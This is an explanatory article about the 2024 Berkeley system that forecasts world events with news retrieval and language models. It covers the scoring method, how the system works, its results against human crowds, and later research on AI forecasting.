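# The 2024 Berkeley system for forecasting with news retrieval and language models

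## The forecasting task and how it was scored

The Berkeley system forecasts world events by searching the news and prompting language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang, Chen Yueh-Han and Jacob Steinhardt built it at the University of California, Berkeley. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reported that the system came close to the accuracy of the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting websites. Over 914 yes-or-no questions, it scored .179 against their .149, on a scale where lower is better. The team posted the paper in February 2024 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

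The system does judgmental forecasting, which means weighing evidence to estimate the probability of an event. Statistical forecasting instead fits a model to a data series, and it works well when past observations are plentiful and the future resembles the past. It is of little use for predicting whether a new rocket will launch this month. To forecast such events, people read the news, look up how often similar events have happened and make rough estimates. This is slow and expensive, and most forecasters record little or none of their reasoning. Halawi and colleagues give these problems as their reasons for automating the work.

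### The platforms and their crowds

The questions come from five websites. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and INFER ask participants for probabilities directly. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the share price serves as a probability.

Each question on these sites has a background description, a rule for deciding the answer, and three dates: when it opens, when it closes to new forecasts, and when the outcome is settled (when it "resolves"). For example, one Metaculus question asked whether SpaceX's Starship would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. It opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but it resolved Yes on 20 April, when the rocket lifted off.

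The crowd forecast is the single probability that a platform derives from all its participants, and each platform calculates it differently. Metaculus takes a weighted median in which a person's t-th forecast on a question has weight e^√t, so a fourth forecast counts about 2.7 times as much as a first. Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts. INFER starts with the plain mean and later gives more weight to people with better records, using a formula that Halawi and colleagues could not find on its website. On the two markets, the crowd forecast is the current price, which an automated trading program adjusts after every bet.

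A typical participant does worse than the crowd forecast. Combining forecasts partly cancels individual errors, and according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the aggregate is also less biased than most participants and updates more often.

It is less clear whether a few of the best forecasters would beat the crowd. A Metaculus employee, in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, recomputed the site's forecasts using only the 5 to 30 participants with the highest reputation scores at the time. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, these small groups did worse on average than the full crowd. This result comes from one site and one way of ranking people, and a large crowd has an advantage because somebody is always updating. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), by contrast, reported that elite crowds beat ordinary crowds three times their size, both in markets and in polls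 that asked for probabilities. The blog Isegoria describes a contest with 508 entrants in which the elite group also did better. The average of everyone's guesses ranked at the 84th percentile, the same as the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accuracy far above that of ordinary participants. The average of the 12 superforecasters who took part ranked at the 97th.

A system that matched the crowd forecast would therefore be more accurate than most individual forecasters on these sites, but it might still be less accurate than a small team of the best ones.

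### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(f − o)²

If an event does not happen, a forecast of 20% scores .2² = .04 and a forecast of 1% scores .0001. If it does happen, the same forecasts score .64 and about .98. A forecast of 50% scores .25 either way, so .25 is the usual mark for a forecaster with no skill. In the Starship case, the last recorded crowd forecast was 73.4%, which scored .071.

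The difference between .04 and .0001 is larger than the gap of .03 between the Berkeley system and the crowd. A forecaster who repeatedly says 20% when 1% was justified will fall behind by about .04 per question.

Squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event has true probability p and the forecaster says f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

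The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe. Statisticians call such a rule "proper". Metaculus gives the example of a simpler rule that is not proper, which scores people by the probability they assigned to what happened, with higher being better. Under that rule, someone who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would average .80 by saying 5% and only .72 by saying 17%.

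No forecaster can remove the second term, p(1 − p), without learning more about the event. It peaks at .25 for a fair coin flip. A Brier score therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill, so scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth should occur. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy. About 37% of the Berkeley questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 37% every time would be almost perfectly calibrated but would give no information about any particular question. Halawi and colleagues computed a score of .234 for this strategy. That is a more demanding baseline than .25, and reaching it requires knowing only how often such questions resolve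 Yes.

### Forecasting the past

Scoring a forecaster on live questions means waiting months for them to resolve. Backtesting avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved and trying to hide everything published after a chosen date. This works poorly with people, because they remember what happened. A language model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, so the model should have no information about later events.

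*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that the Berkeley system inherited. The team, which included Steinhardt, collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments into a dataset named Autocast. They paired the questions with more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date, so that a model could read only what a human forecaster could have read on the day.

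A backtest must keep news and training data from after the simulated date away from the forecaster. If either gets through, the result is called temporal leakage, and it inflates the forecaster's score. The Berkeley system uses three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0613 have a training cutoff of September 2021, and GPT-4-1106-Preview has a cutoff of April 2023. (One passage in the appendix of the conference paper says December 2023, which contradicts the paper's table and main text.) To check the cutoffs, Halawi and colleagues asked the models about 20 major events from June to September 2023, and the models either said they did not know or made up an answer. GPT-4-1106-Preview then correctly answered all 20 questions about events between November 2022 and January 2023. Both results fit the April date, although 20 questions about major events would not detect scattered knowledge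 of minor ones.

### The questions

The raw collection holds 48,754 questions and about 7.2 million individual forecasts, from 2015 to 2024. (The main text of the conference version gives 50,343 questions, but its tables add up to the lower number.) Much of it was unusable, so Halawi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 flag questions that were ill-defined or too personal, such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?", then went through the rest by hand. They also dropped market questions with little trading and kept only yes-or-no questions, after splitting multiple-choice ones into that form.

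The questions were split by date. Every test question opened after 1 June 2023, and every training or validation question resolved before then. The validation set is for choosing among versions of a system before the final test. Removing questions that opened before that date and resolved after it left 5,516.

| Platform | Raw questions | Training | Validation | Test | Crowd's Brier score, raw yes-or-no questions |
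|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 8,881 | 1,576 | 230 | 275 | .130 |
| Good Judgment Open | 2,592 | 806 | 161 | 38 | .134 |
| INFER | 308 | 52 | 50 | 4 | .079 |
| Polymarket | 12,689 | 70 | 229 | 300 | .158 |
| Manifold | 24,284 | 1,258 | 170 | 297 | .155 |
| All | 48,754 | 3,762 | 840 | 914 | |

Polymarket supplies 2% of the training questions but a third of the test questions, and the two markets together make up 65% of the test set. The crowd scores worst on these markets. The average scores don't show whether their crowds are weaker or their questions are harder, but a system tested mostly on Good Judgment Open and INFER would have been compared with a crowd that scored better.

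The dates also limit test questions to at most about nine months, because each had to open after 1 June 2023 and resolve before the paper appeared the following February. Across the dataset, the average question was open for about 70 days and resolved after 42.

### Five dates for each question

People on these sites revise their forecasts as news comes in, and a fair comparison has to catch them at several moments. Halawi and colleagues gave each question up to five retrieval dates. A retrieval date is the simulated date of a forecast: the system may use only articles published by then, and its probability goes up against the crowd forecast of the same day. The k-th date, for k from 1 to 5, is

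begin + (close − begin − 1)^(k/5)

with the differences in days. For a question open for 70 days the base is 69. Its fifth root is about 2.3, so the first date comes about 2 days after opening, and the others follow at about days 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates bunch near the start because questions tend to attract most activity soon after they open, and because some closing dates lie long after the matter is settled.

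Dates after a question has resolved are excluded. For example, a 70-day question that resolves on day 42 loses its fifth date. The Starship question would keep two dates, roughly 1.6 and 2.7 days after opening. On average, 86% of the dates remain.

The five dates are spaced using each question's closing date, which is known from the start and so doesn't hint at the answer. Spacing them between opening and resolution would let every question keep all five dates, but it would give away answers. A question of the form "Will this happen by 30 April?" can resolve early only if the event happens, so five dates bunched into the first three days of a two-week question would be a sign that the answer was Yes.

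The averaging also introduces a smaller distortion. Halawi and colleagues average each question's Brier scores over the dates when it was still open, and then average over questions. When a question resolves early, its first dates count for more than they would have otherwise. Metaculus illustrates the problem with the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If the days after an early resolution are dropped, a forecaster can gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by keeping those days in the average with a score of zero. The Berkeley average has no such correction, so it slightly favours high early forecasts. The system and the crowd are scored on the same dates with the same averaging, so this should matter less for comparing them than for either score alone.

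### Where machines stood before

The first results on Autocast were poor. The best model that Zou and colleagues trained answered 65.4% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing and 92.4% for the human crowd. Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, raised the figure to 67.9%, mostly by using GPT-3 to rate each article's relevance and summarise it before passing the result to a smaller model. They left newer models out of the comparison because training data from after mid-2021 might have contained the answers.

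These percentages are not very comparable with results on the Berkeley questions. The crowd's 92.4% comes from its final forecast before each question closed, when most of the evidence was available, while the Berkeley comparison also includes the crowd's early forecasts. Zou and colleagues also balanced their questions by reversing the wording of some, so that neither answer was the safer guess. In the Berkeley test set, 62% of questions resolved No, so always answering No would be right 62% of the time.

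Before building their system, Halawi and colleagues tried 14 language models from 2023 on the test questions without giving them any news. They used two prompts: one that asked only for a probability, and a scratchpad prompt that asked the model to write out its reasoning in steps before giving a probability.

| Model | Bare probability | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | .208 | .209 |
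| GPT-4-0613 | .219 | .222 |
| Claude-2.1 | .220 | .215 |
| Llama-2-13B | .226 | .268 |
| Gemini-Pro | .243 | .230 |
| Mistral-8x7B-Instruct | .238 | .238 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | .274 | .261 |
| Llama-2-70B | .283 | .282 |

Most of the 14 models scored near .25 or worse. Eight failed under both instructions to beat .234, the score from always predicting 37%. Predicting each platform's own rate of Yes answers scores about .22. Only the GPT-4 and Claude-2 models did better than that, and all of them except GPT-4-1106-Preview did so by .005 or less. Writing out the reasoning did not consistently improve scores, and it gave models more opportunity to refuse. In a trial on 200 validation questions, the best of four scratchpad prompts averaged 88 refusals.

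Even the best model score, .208, was much worse than the crowd's .149, but the models had less information. Their instructions gave the question's opening day as today's date, and their training data ended months or years before that. The crowd's score also averages over later dates, when its members had read more recent news.

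## How the system turns a question into a probability

The Berkeley system searches for news about a question, has language models reason about what it finds, and combines six of their forecasts into one. For example, on 13 June 2023 Metaculus asked whether Reddit would change or delay its planned charges for software developers before 1 July. Thousands of Reddit communities were protesting against the charges. The next day, the crowd forecast was 40%, and one of the system's models forecast 20%. Reddit kept to its plan, and the question resolved No.

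### Finding the news

GPT-4-1106-Preview first writes search queries from two prompts, one for queries that would help with the forecast and one for breaking the question into sub-questions and writing queries from those. For an election, Halawi and colleagues found that the first prompt led directly to polling data, while the sub-questions also covered campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events. The two sets of queries overlapped little, so the system uses both, along with the question itself as a query.

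Each query goes to NewsCatcher and Google News, and each service returns up to 10 English-language articles. The search covers the period from the question's opening to the retrieval date, so the Reddit forecast drew on only two days of news. The team chose these two services from five after a small trial on 24 open questions, in which GPT-4 rated the relevance of the articles each service found. Google News scored 39 in total and NewsCatcher 35, while the other three scored between 16.5 and 30.5.

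The search can return more than 50 articles, many of them irrelevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo rates each one from 1 to 6, and the system drops those rated 3 or less. The model reads only the title and the first 250 words, which saves about 70% of the cost. Halawi and colleagues compared these ratings with GPT-4's ratings of the full text of 169 articles. The filter kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 considered relevant, and 65% of those it kept were relevant. The researchers call both figures high, though the filter lost about a quarter of the relevant articles and about a third of those it kept were irrelevant.

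GPT-3.5-Turbo then condenses each remaining article to 100 words or fewer. Its prompt includes the forecasting question so that the summaries keep the details that matter for the forecast. The system passes the 15 most relevant summaries to the next step. In the Reddit case, these covered the chief executive's refusals to back down and an internal memo in which he told staff that the protest would pass.

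The Berkeley system writes all its search queries before it reads any articles. Most later systems let the model search, read and search again, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the two approaches for a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They tested it with two unnamed search providers on ForecastBench, a public benchmark with questions from prediction markets and from datasets that track world events.

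| Search method | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed round of three queries | .1174 | .1217 |
| Repeated searching by the model | .1140 | .1182 |

Without any search the score was .1230. Searching repeatedly instead of in a fixed round improved the score by about .003 with either provider, and using the better provider improved it by about .004 with either method. A fixed round of searches with the weaker provider was hardly better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from news. The effect of search was much larger in a live test on 64 markets, where Alur and colleagues scored .1002 with search and .3609 without it, which is worse than the score from always answering 50%.

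*FutureSim* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, GPT-5.5. In a replay of past news, the model forecast clearly better when it searched repeatedly than when it made a single query. With a single query, its skill score was strongly negative, meaning that it did worse than the reference forecast.

More searches do not always help. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that first sets up a quantitative model of the question and then searches for the numbers to put in it. This system averaged 11.7 searches and scored .0802 (lower is better), while a version that searched first averaged 23.9 searches and scored .0882. The test had only 37 events, so the reduction in searches is better established than the gain in accuracy.

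The choice of search service may matter more than any of this. *ForecastGym* (2026) recorded what four commercial services returned for 150 open questions and later gave the same results to several models. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to .043, more than the difference between the models. By comparison, the gap between the Berkeley system and the crowd was .030.

### Reasoning about the evidence

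The article summaries go to the models along with the question, its background, the rule for resolving it and the dates. Halawi and colleagues wrote 15 scratchpad prompts by hand and tested them on the validation set. The best one asks the model to:

1. rephrase the question and expand on it;
2. give reasons why the answer might be No, and rate the strength of each;
3. do the same for Yes;
4. weigh up these reasons as a superforecaster would;
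5. state a first probability;
6. check whether this is too confident or not confident enough, and consider anything it has missed, such as how often similar events happen;
7. state a final probability.

The steps address the team's finding in its first trials that models misread questions or were too sure of their answers. In the Reddit forecast, the model rated the chief executive's firm stance as a strong reason for No. It rated a possible exodus of users and developers as a moderate reason for Yes, and the company's talks with individual customers as a weak one.

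Written reasoning also makes some errors easy to find. One test question asked whether *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on its opening weekend. The retrieved articles contained projections that *Barbie* would do better, but the model treated them as actual results and answered 95%. The crowd forecast was 73%, and the question resolved No.

Some later systems have the model keep a running record of its beliefs and revise it after each search. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* beat the leading ForecastBench methods of April 2026 on 400 past questions. Its designers also tried having the model estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under either outcome, then using a formula to update the probability. This was less accurate than letting the model revise the probability itself.

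### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

The system also uses a version of GPT-4-0613 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further on examples chosen for this task. Good examples from human forecasters were scarce. Outcomes are easy to collect, but training directly on them can worsen a model's calibration, because the model may learn to forecast close to 0% or 100% even when the evidence supports 60%.

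The team used language models to produce the fine-tuning examples. For each training question, it retrieved two different sets of articles and gave each set to GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude-2.1 with four different scratchpad prompts, producing 16 forecasts with written reasoning. Of the 73,632 forecasts, the team kept the 13,253 that had a better Brier score than the crowd forecast and were within 15 percentage points of it. It then fine-tuned a model to produce the reasoning followed by a target probability, the average of the original forecast and the crowd forecast.

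Suppose the crowd forecast is 40%, the model's is 30%, and the event does not happen. The model scores .09 and the crowd .16, and they are 10 points apart, so the example is kept with a target of 35%. A forecast of 20% would score better, at .04, but it is 20 points from the crowd forecast and would be thrown out. The Reddit forecast had these numbers, so it would have failed the test if it had come from a training question.

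The 15-point limit is meant to prevent overconfidence. When an event does not happen, every forecast below the crowd's scores better than the crowd's, however poor the reasoning. Without a limit, the examples would include many extreme forecasts that were merely lucky. The limit and the averaging keep every target within 7.5 points of the crowd forecast, but they also mean the model learns little from cases where the crowd was badly wrong. The crowd's judgement also influences the system through this training, even though the prompts omit the crowd forecast for the question at hand.

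Because of its budget, the team trained the model on only the 6,000 most recent examples. These examples left out the scratchpad instructions, so the model had to learn which kind of reasoning suits which question. When the model was asked whether Israel would openly carry out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, it drew up a decision tree without being told to. One of the prompts used to generate the training examples had asked for decision trees.

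### Learning from outcomes and market prices

Later builders went back to training on outcomes, using reinforcement learning. The model generates several forecasts for the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Because the Brier score favours honest probabilities, a reward based on it doesn't encourage extreme forecasts. A single outcome is still a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a six. The correct forecast of one in six never receives the full reward, but a forecast of 100% sometimes does.

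Levy, then at Oxford, used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to test how much this noise matters. Levy treated each answer as a percentage and flipped a simulated coin with that probability to produce an "outcome". After 512 examples, a small model trained on the coin flips got about 65% of the answers right, no better than the 67.5% it got when rewarded only for correct formatting. It got about 75% right when trained on the answers themselves.

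Levy then trained small models to match Polymarket prices on 512 heavily traded questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring −.42 against −.62 on a measure where higher is better. The score measures agreement with traders, not accuracy about events. Claude improved more than the small models when they were all given longer news summaries.

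Training on real outcomes failed in the same thesis. The models, which looked up old versions of Wikipedia articles themselves, ended up forecasting 50% for every question. But in a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the method had divided rewards by their standard deviation, a step that other researchers had since found to harm calibration. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against training on outcomes than it first seemed.

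In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) left out that step and had more success. They used language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They preferred these to yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning gets those right about half the time. The questions needed heavy filtering, since more than 40% of those selected contained their own answer. Training on questions that still gave away answers made the model worse at forecasting.

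The reward also needed care. For an answer given with confidence q, the adapted Brier score is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

An answer given at 10% confidence earns 0.19 if right and loses 0.01 if wrong. Because unlikely guesses could earn so little, a model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every right answer, which cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone ruined the model's calibration.

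Their final model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size. Training only on short-answer questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 of those to the training set.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had their model search for its own news during training, unlike OpenForecaster8B and the models that Levy trained on market prices. They rewarded it by Brier score on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Over the course of training, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. It did better than four leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.5, when all of them used the same search tools.

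It is still unclear which reward works best. Outcomes are authoritative, but they arrive late and do not show which search or argument helped. Market prices give more frequent feedback, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that they also reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. Another option is to grade the research itself against a list of criteria, so that a lucky guess receives a lower reward than a well-supported forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that earlier work on such grading did not settle how to choose criteria for forecasting.

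### Combining the forecasts

For each question, the Berkeley system collects three forecasts from GPT-4-1106-Preview, using the three best scratchpad prompts, and three from the fine-tuned model, whose answers vary from run to run. It averages the six after halving the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and sharing the removed weight equally among the other five. Halawi and colleagues call this a trimmed mean, although the usual trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values.

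Take forecasts of 10, 15, 20, 20, 25 and 60%. The median is 20%, so 60% is the outlier. Its weight falls from 1/6 to 1/12, or 5/60, and each of the others rises to 11/60:

(11/60)(10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 25) + (5/60)(60) = 16.5 + 5 = 21.5%

A plain mean would give 25%.

The exact rule made very little difference. On the validation set the trimmed mean scored .1649, the median .1651 and the plain mean .1656, while the individual forecasts averaged .1676. Some gain is guaranteed, because for forecasts fᵢ with mean f̄ and outcome o,

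average of (fᵢ − o)² = (f̄ − o)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree, and it is exactly how much the plain mean reduces the squared error. Here it was .1676 − .1656 = .0020. The square root is about .045, so a typical forecast was only four or five percentage points from its group's mean, which left averaging little to correct.

Halawi and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 to read all six forecasts and settle on one number, but this scored .1691, worse than the average single forecast. Alur and colleagues also got a worse score when a model combined ten forecasts (.1168) than when they took the plain mean (.1140). They found that the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got .1125 by having a model identify the disagreements, run new searches to resolve them, and replace the mean only when it was highly confident.

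Another way to get more from averaging is to use models that make different mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 models in 16 overlapping groups on ForecastBench. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model when their forecasts were combined using weights learned from other questions. This overstates what a user could expect, because the researchers chose the best pair by its test score. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% did as well as the strongest model when combined with learned weights, and 6% did when combined with a plain average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not consistently help.

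### Adjusting the final probability

The Berkeley system reports the combined forecast as it stands. Many later systems adjust it, because language models tend to stay too close to 50%. A common method is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant d:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = d × log(p / (1 − p))

With d = √3, the value that Alur and colleagues took from earlier research, a forecast of 20% becomes about 8% and one of 60% becomes about 67%. The adjustment improved their score from .1140 to .1076, nearly twice the gain from replacing a fixed round of queries with repeated searching. When they fitted the adjustment to the Berkeley questions and applied it to ForecastBench, the score was .1104, so the best correction depends partly on the questions. The adjustment also worsens the score when a forecast is wrong. If the event happens, a forecast of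 20% scores .64, but one of 8% scores about .85.

### What each part contributed

Halawi and colleagues tested reduced versions of their system on the same 914 questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, no news | .206 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, with news | .186 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5, with news | .183 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-0613, with news | .182 |
| Full system | .179 |

News accounts for .020 of the total improvement of .027, or about three quarters. The reasoning prompt seems to have helped little by itself. Without news, the model scored .206 with the improved prompts and .208 when asked for only a probability.

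The remaining .007 comes from adding the fine-tuned model to GPT-4-1106-Preview. Part of this gain is probably from mixing two models, since the full system also beats the fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 by .003. These differences are small compared with standard errors of .002 to .003 on each score. The team did not test fine-tuning without news, so the shares might change if the parts were added in a different order.

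Fine-tuning made the choice of model less important. Without news or fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had scored .261 at best, far behind GPT-4-0613 at .219, but the fine-tuned versions were only .001 apart. GPT-3.5 had an advantage because it was trained on all the selected examples, and GPT-4-0613 on fewer than half of them. Halawi and colleagues expected the newer GPT-4-1106-Preview to do better still, but OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it.

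## How close it came to the crowd, and how far to trust the test

The Berkeley system scored .179 over the 914 test questions, and the crowd scored .149. GPT-4-1106-Preview, the best model without news, scored .208, so the system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd. Always answering 37% would have scored .234. The crowd improved on that score by .085 and the system by .055, about two thirds as much.

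Halawi and colleagues also measured accuracy, or how often a forecast fell on the right side of 50%. The system scored 71.5% and the crowd 77.0%, while always answering No would have scored 62%. The team used this measure to compare the system with the earlier Autocast models, the best of which scored 67.9%. But accuracy counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, so it doesn't penalize underconfidence. The Brier scores are a better measure of how good the probabilities are.

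### Results by platform and subject

| Platform | Test questions | System | Crowd | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | .134 | .104 | .030 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | .193 | .157 | .036 |
| INFER | 4 | .247 | .310 | −.063 |
| Polymarket | 300 | .172 | .127 | .045 |
| Manifold | 297 | .219 | .200 | .019 |

The system beat the crowd only on INFER, which supplied four questions. Among the three large platforms, it came closest to the crowd on Manifold, possibly because Manifold's crowd is weaker. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus noticeably outperformed Manifold on the same questions.

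Results also varied by subject. The system nearly matched the crowd on sports (.175 against .171) and health (.074 against .063), but was well behind on economics and business (.198 against .147) and on arts and recreation (.221 against .146). Halawi and colleagues warn that these samples are small and the differences may be noise. They also write that the system was far behind on environment and energy, but their table doesn't include that category.

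### Forecasting only under favourable conditions

Human forecasters choose which questions to answer and when, and Halawi and colleagues tried making the system similarly selective. On the validation set, it had done best relative to the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found many articles. The team turned these observations into three conditions and applied them to the test set.

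| Condition | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast between 30 and 70% | 51% | .238 | .240 | .233 |
| First three retrieval dates | 84% | .186 | .162 | .159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | .175 | .142 | .140 |
| All three | 22% | .240 | .247 | .237 |

When all three conditions held, the system beat the crowd by .007. This result and the .002 lead in the first row are the main support for the abstract's claim that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings".

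Both scores are close to .25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%. In June 2023, Polymarket asked whether Donald Trump would attend the first Republican primary debate. Two days after the question opened, the crowd forecast was 60% and one of the system's models forecast 55%. Trump stayed away, and the model scored better than the crowd (.30 against .36) only because its forecast was nearer to 50%.

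The margin is also small for the amount of data. Halawi and colleagues call it significant, at more than 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. Their standard errors treat every forecast as independent, although a single question can supply several, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the true error. The 22% amounts to roughly 860 forecasts on 390 questions. If repeated forecasts on a question added no information, the standard errors would be about 1.5 times as large, and a lead of .007 would be hard to tell from chance. The .030 gap on the full test would still be distinguishable from chance after the same correction.

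The first condition also favours the system because it removes the crowd's most confident forecasts, where the crowd does best. A well-calibrated crowd that stays between 30 and 70% has an expected score of at least .21, while the system can still give any probability. Because the rule depends on the crowd forecast, it works only for questions that a crowd has already answered.

Much of the system's advantage in validation disappeared in the test. On questions where the crowd was unsure, the system beat the crowd in validation, scoring .199 against .246, but its lead in the test was only .238 against .240. Having at least five articles did not help either, as the system trailed the crowd by .033 on those forecasts, slightly more than on the full set.

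One likely reason is that the team chose its prompts, number of articles and averaging rule using the same validation questions, which tends to inflate the scores. Some of the answers may also have been in GPT-4-1106-Preview's training data, which run to April 2023. Every validation question resolved before June of that year.

### Averaging the system with the crowd

The system can still improve the forecasts of a crowd that outperforms it. Halawi and colleagues averaged the two forecasts, giving the crowd four times the weight of the system, a ratio they had chosen on the validation set. If the crowd forecasts 40% and the system forecasts 20%, the blend is (4 × 40 + 20) / 5 = 36%. Blending improved the score from .149 for the crowd alone to .146.

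A less accurate forecaster can help because its errors are different. If the system has weight w, then

blend's score = (1 − w) × crowd's score + w × system's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. With w = .2, the first two terms add up to .155. For the blend to score .146, D must be about .056, which means that the system and the crowd typically disagreed by some 24 percentage points. The system was therefore not just producing a noisier copy of the crowd forecast.

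The gain of .003 is about as large as the standard errors. It also seems to depend on the news search, since blending in GPT-4-1106-Preview without news gave .150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. Blending helped more on questions where the crowd was unsure. There, a plain average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts improved the crowd's score from .240 to .233.

### Hedging and misreading

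Halawi and colleagues suspect that the system scores worse than the crowd because it hedges. It trailed most when the crowd was nearly certain, and its score improved more slowly than the crowd's as questions approached resolution. Their example is a question on whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost the speakership of the US House of Representatives, would resign his seat by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system found articles from that day saying he had announced nothing. The crowd forecast had fallen to 1%, but the fine-tuned model still gave 20%.

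The team suggests that safety training may have made the models avoid firm answers, but it did not test this. A commenter replied that the McCarthy forecast was a failure of reasoning. The news was from the 30th and the deadline was the same day, but the model did not seem to account for how little time remained. If so, 20% was its actual estimate, and training it to give firmer answers would not fix the mistake.

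The *Barbie* forecast went wrong in the opposite direction. The model treated box-office projections as results and answered 95%, which scored .90, while the crowd's 73% scored .53. The prompt included a check for overconfidence, but the model's response described its figure as based on concrete data. Its score was .37 worse than the crowd's, about nine times the gap on the McCarthy forecast.

Pushing forecasts away from 50% doesn't always improve them. The adjustment that Alur and colleagues used would improve the McCarthy score by .03 but worsen the *Barbie* score by .09. Halawi and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so these cases don't show which kind of error is more common.

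Calibration is a broader check, because a system that habitually hedged would give 20% to events that almost never happen. The paper reports calibration errors of .42 for the system and .38 for the crowd. These figures are hard to believe, because they would mean that stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by around 40 percentage points, yet Halawi and colleagues describe both forecasters as well calibrated. The team may instead have computed something close to the square roots of the two Brier scores, which are .42 and .39.

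The paper's calibration plots are better evidence, and the team reads them as showing that both the system and the crowd were well calibrated. If so, general underconfidence in the system's forecasts explains little of the .030 gap, and the crowd was mainly better at telling which events would happen.

### Is .03 a small gap?

FutureSearch argued in September 2024 that the paper's title and conclusions could mislead readers. Halawi and colleagues had written that the GPT-4 and Claude-2 models beat the .25 baseline by a "large margin" of more than .02. FutureSearch replied that the .03 gap between the system and the crowd is also large by that standard.

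FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest, since simple AI systems that forecast better than people would make much of its own work obsolete. It praised the paper's methods and called the paper by far the best of the four it reviewed. One of its criticisms seems mistaken. It faulted an example in which the search found only YouTube links and tweets, but the example appears to be a sample record from the dataset, whose links came from the question's description and comments.

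The objection about the size of the gap is stronger. FutureSearch cites average scores of .146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and .195 for those of all participants on Good Judgment Open. The gap between the Berkeley system and the crowd is about three fifths of that difference. The title's "Approaching" is easier to defend than the abstract's statement that the system "nears" the crowd.

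### Could the answers have leaked?

All these scores come from a backtest, so temporal leakage could have improved them. Information from after the forecast dates could have reached the system through the models' training data, the news search or the choice of questions.

Leakage from the training data seems the least worrying problem. When asked about 20 events after their cutoffs, the models denied knowing about them or made up answers, but a denial is weak evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) gives an example with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, GPT-4o replied that it knew of none, but it gave the correct date and place after the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November. They note that it could have guessed, because in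 October the press had discussed a possible meeting.

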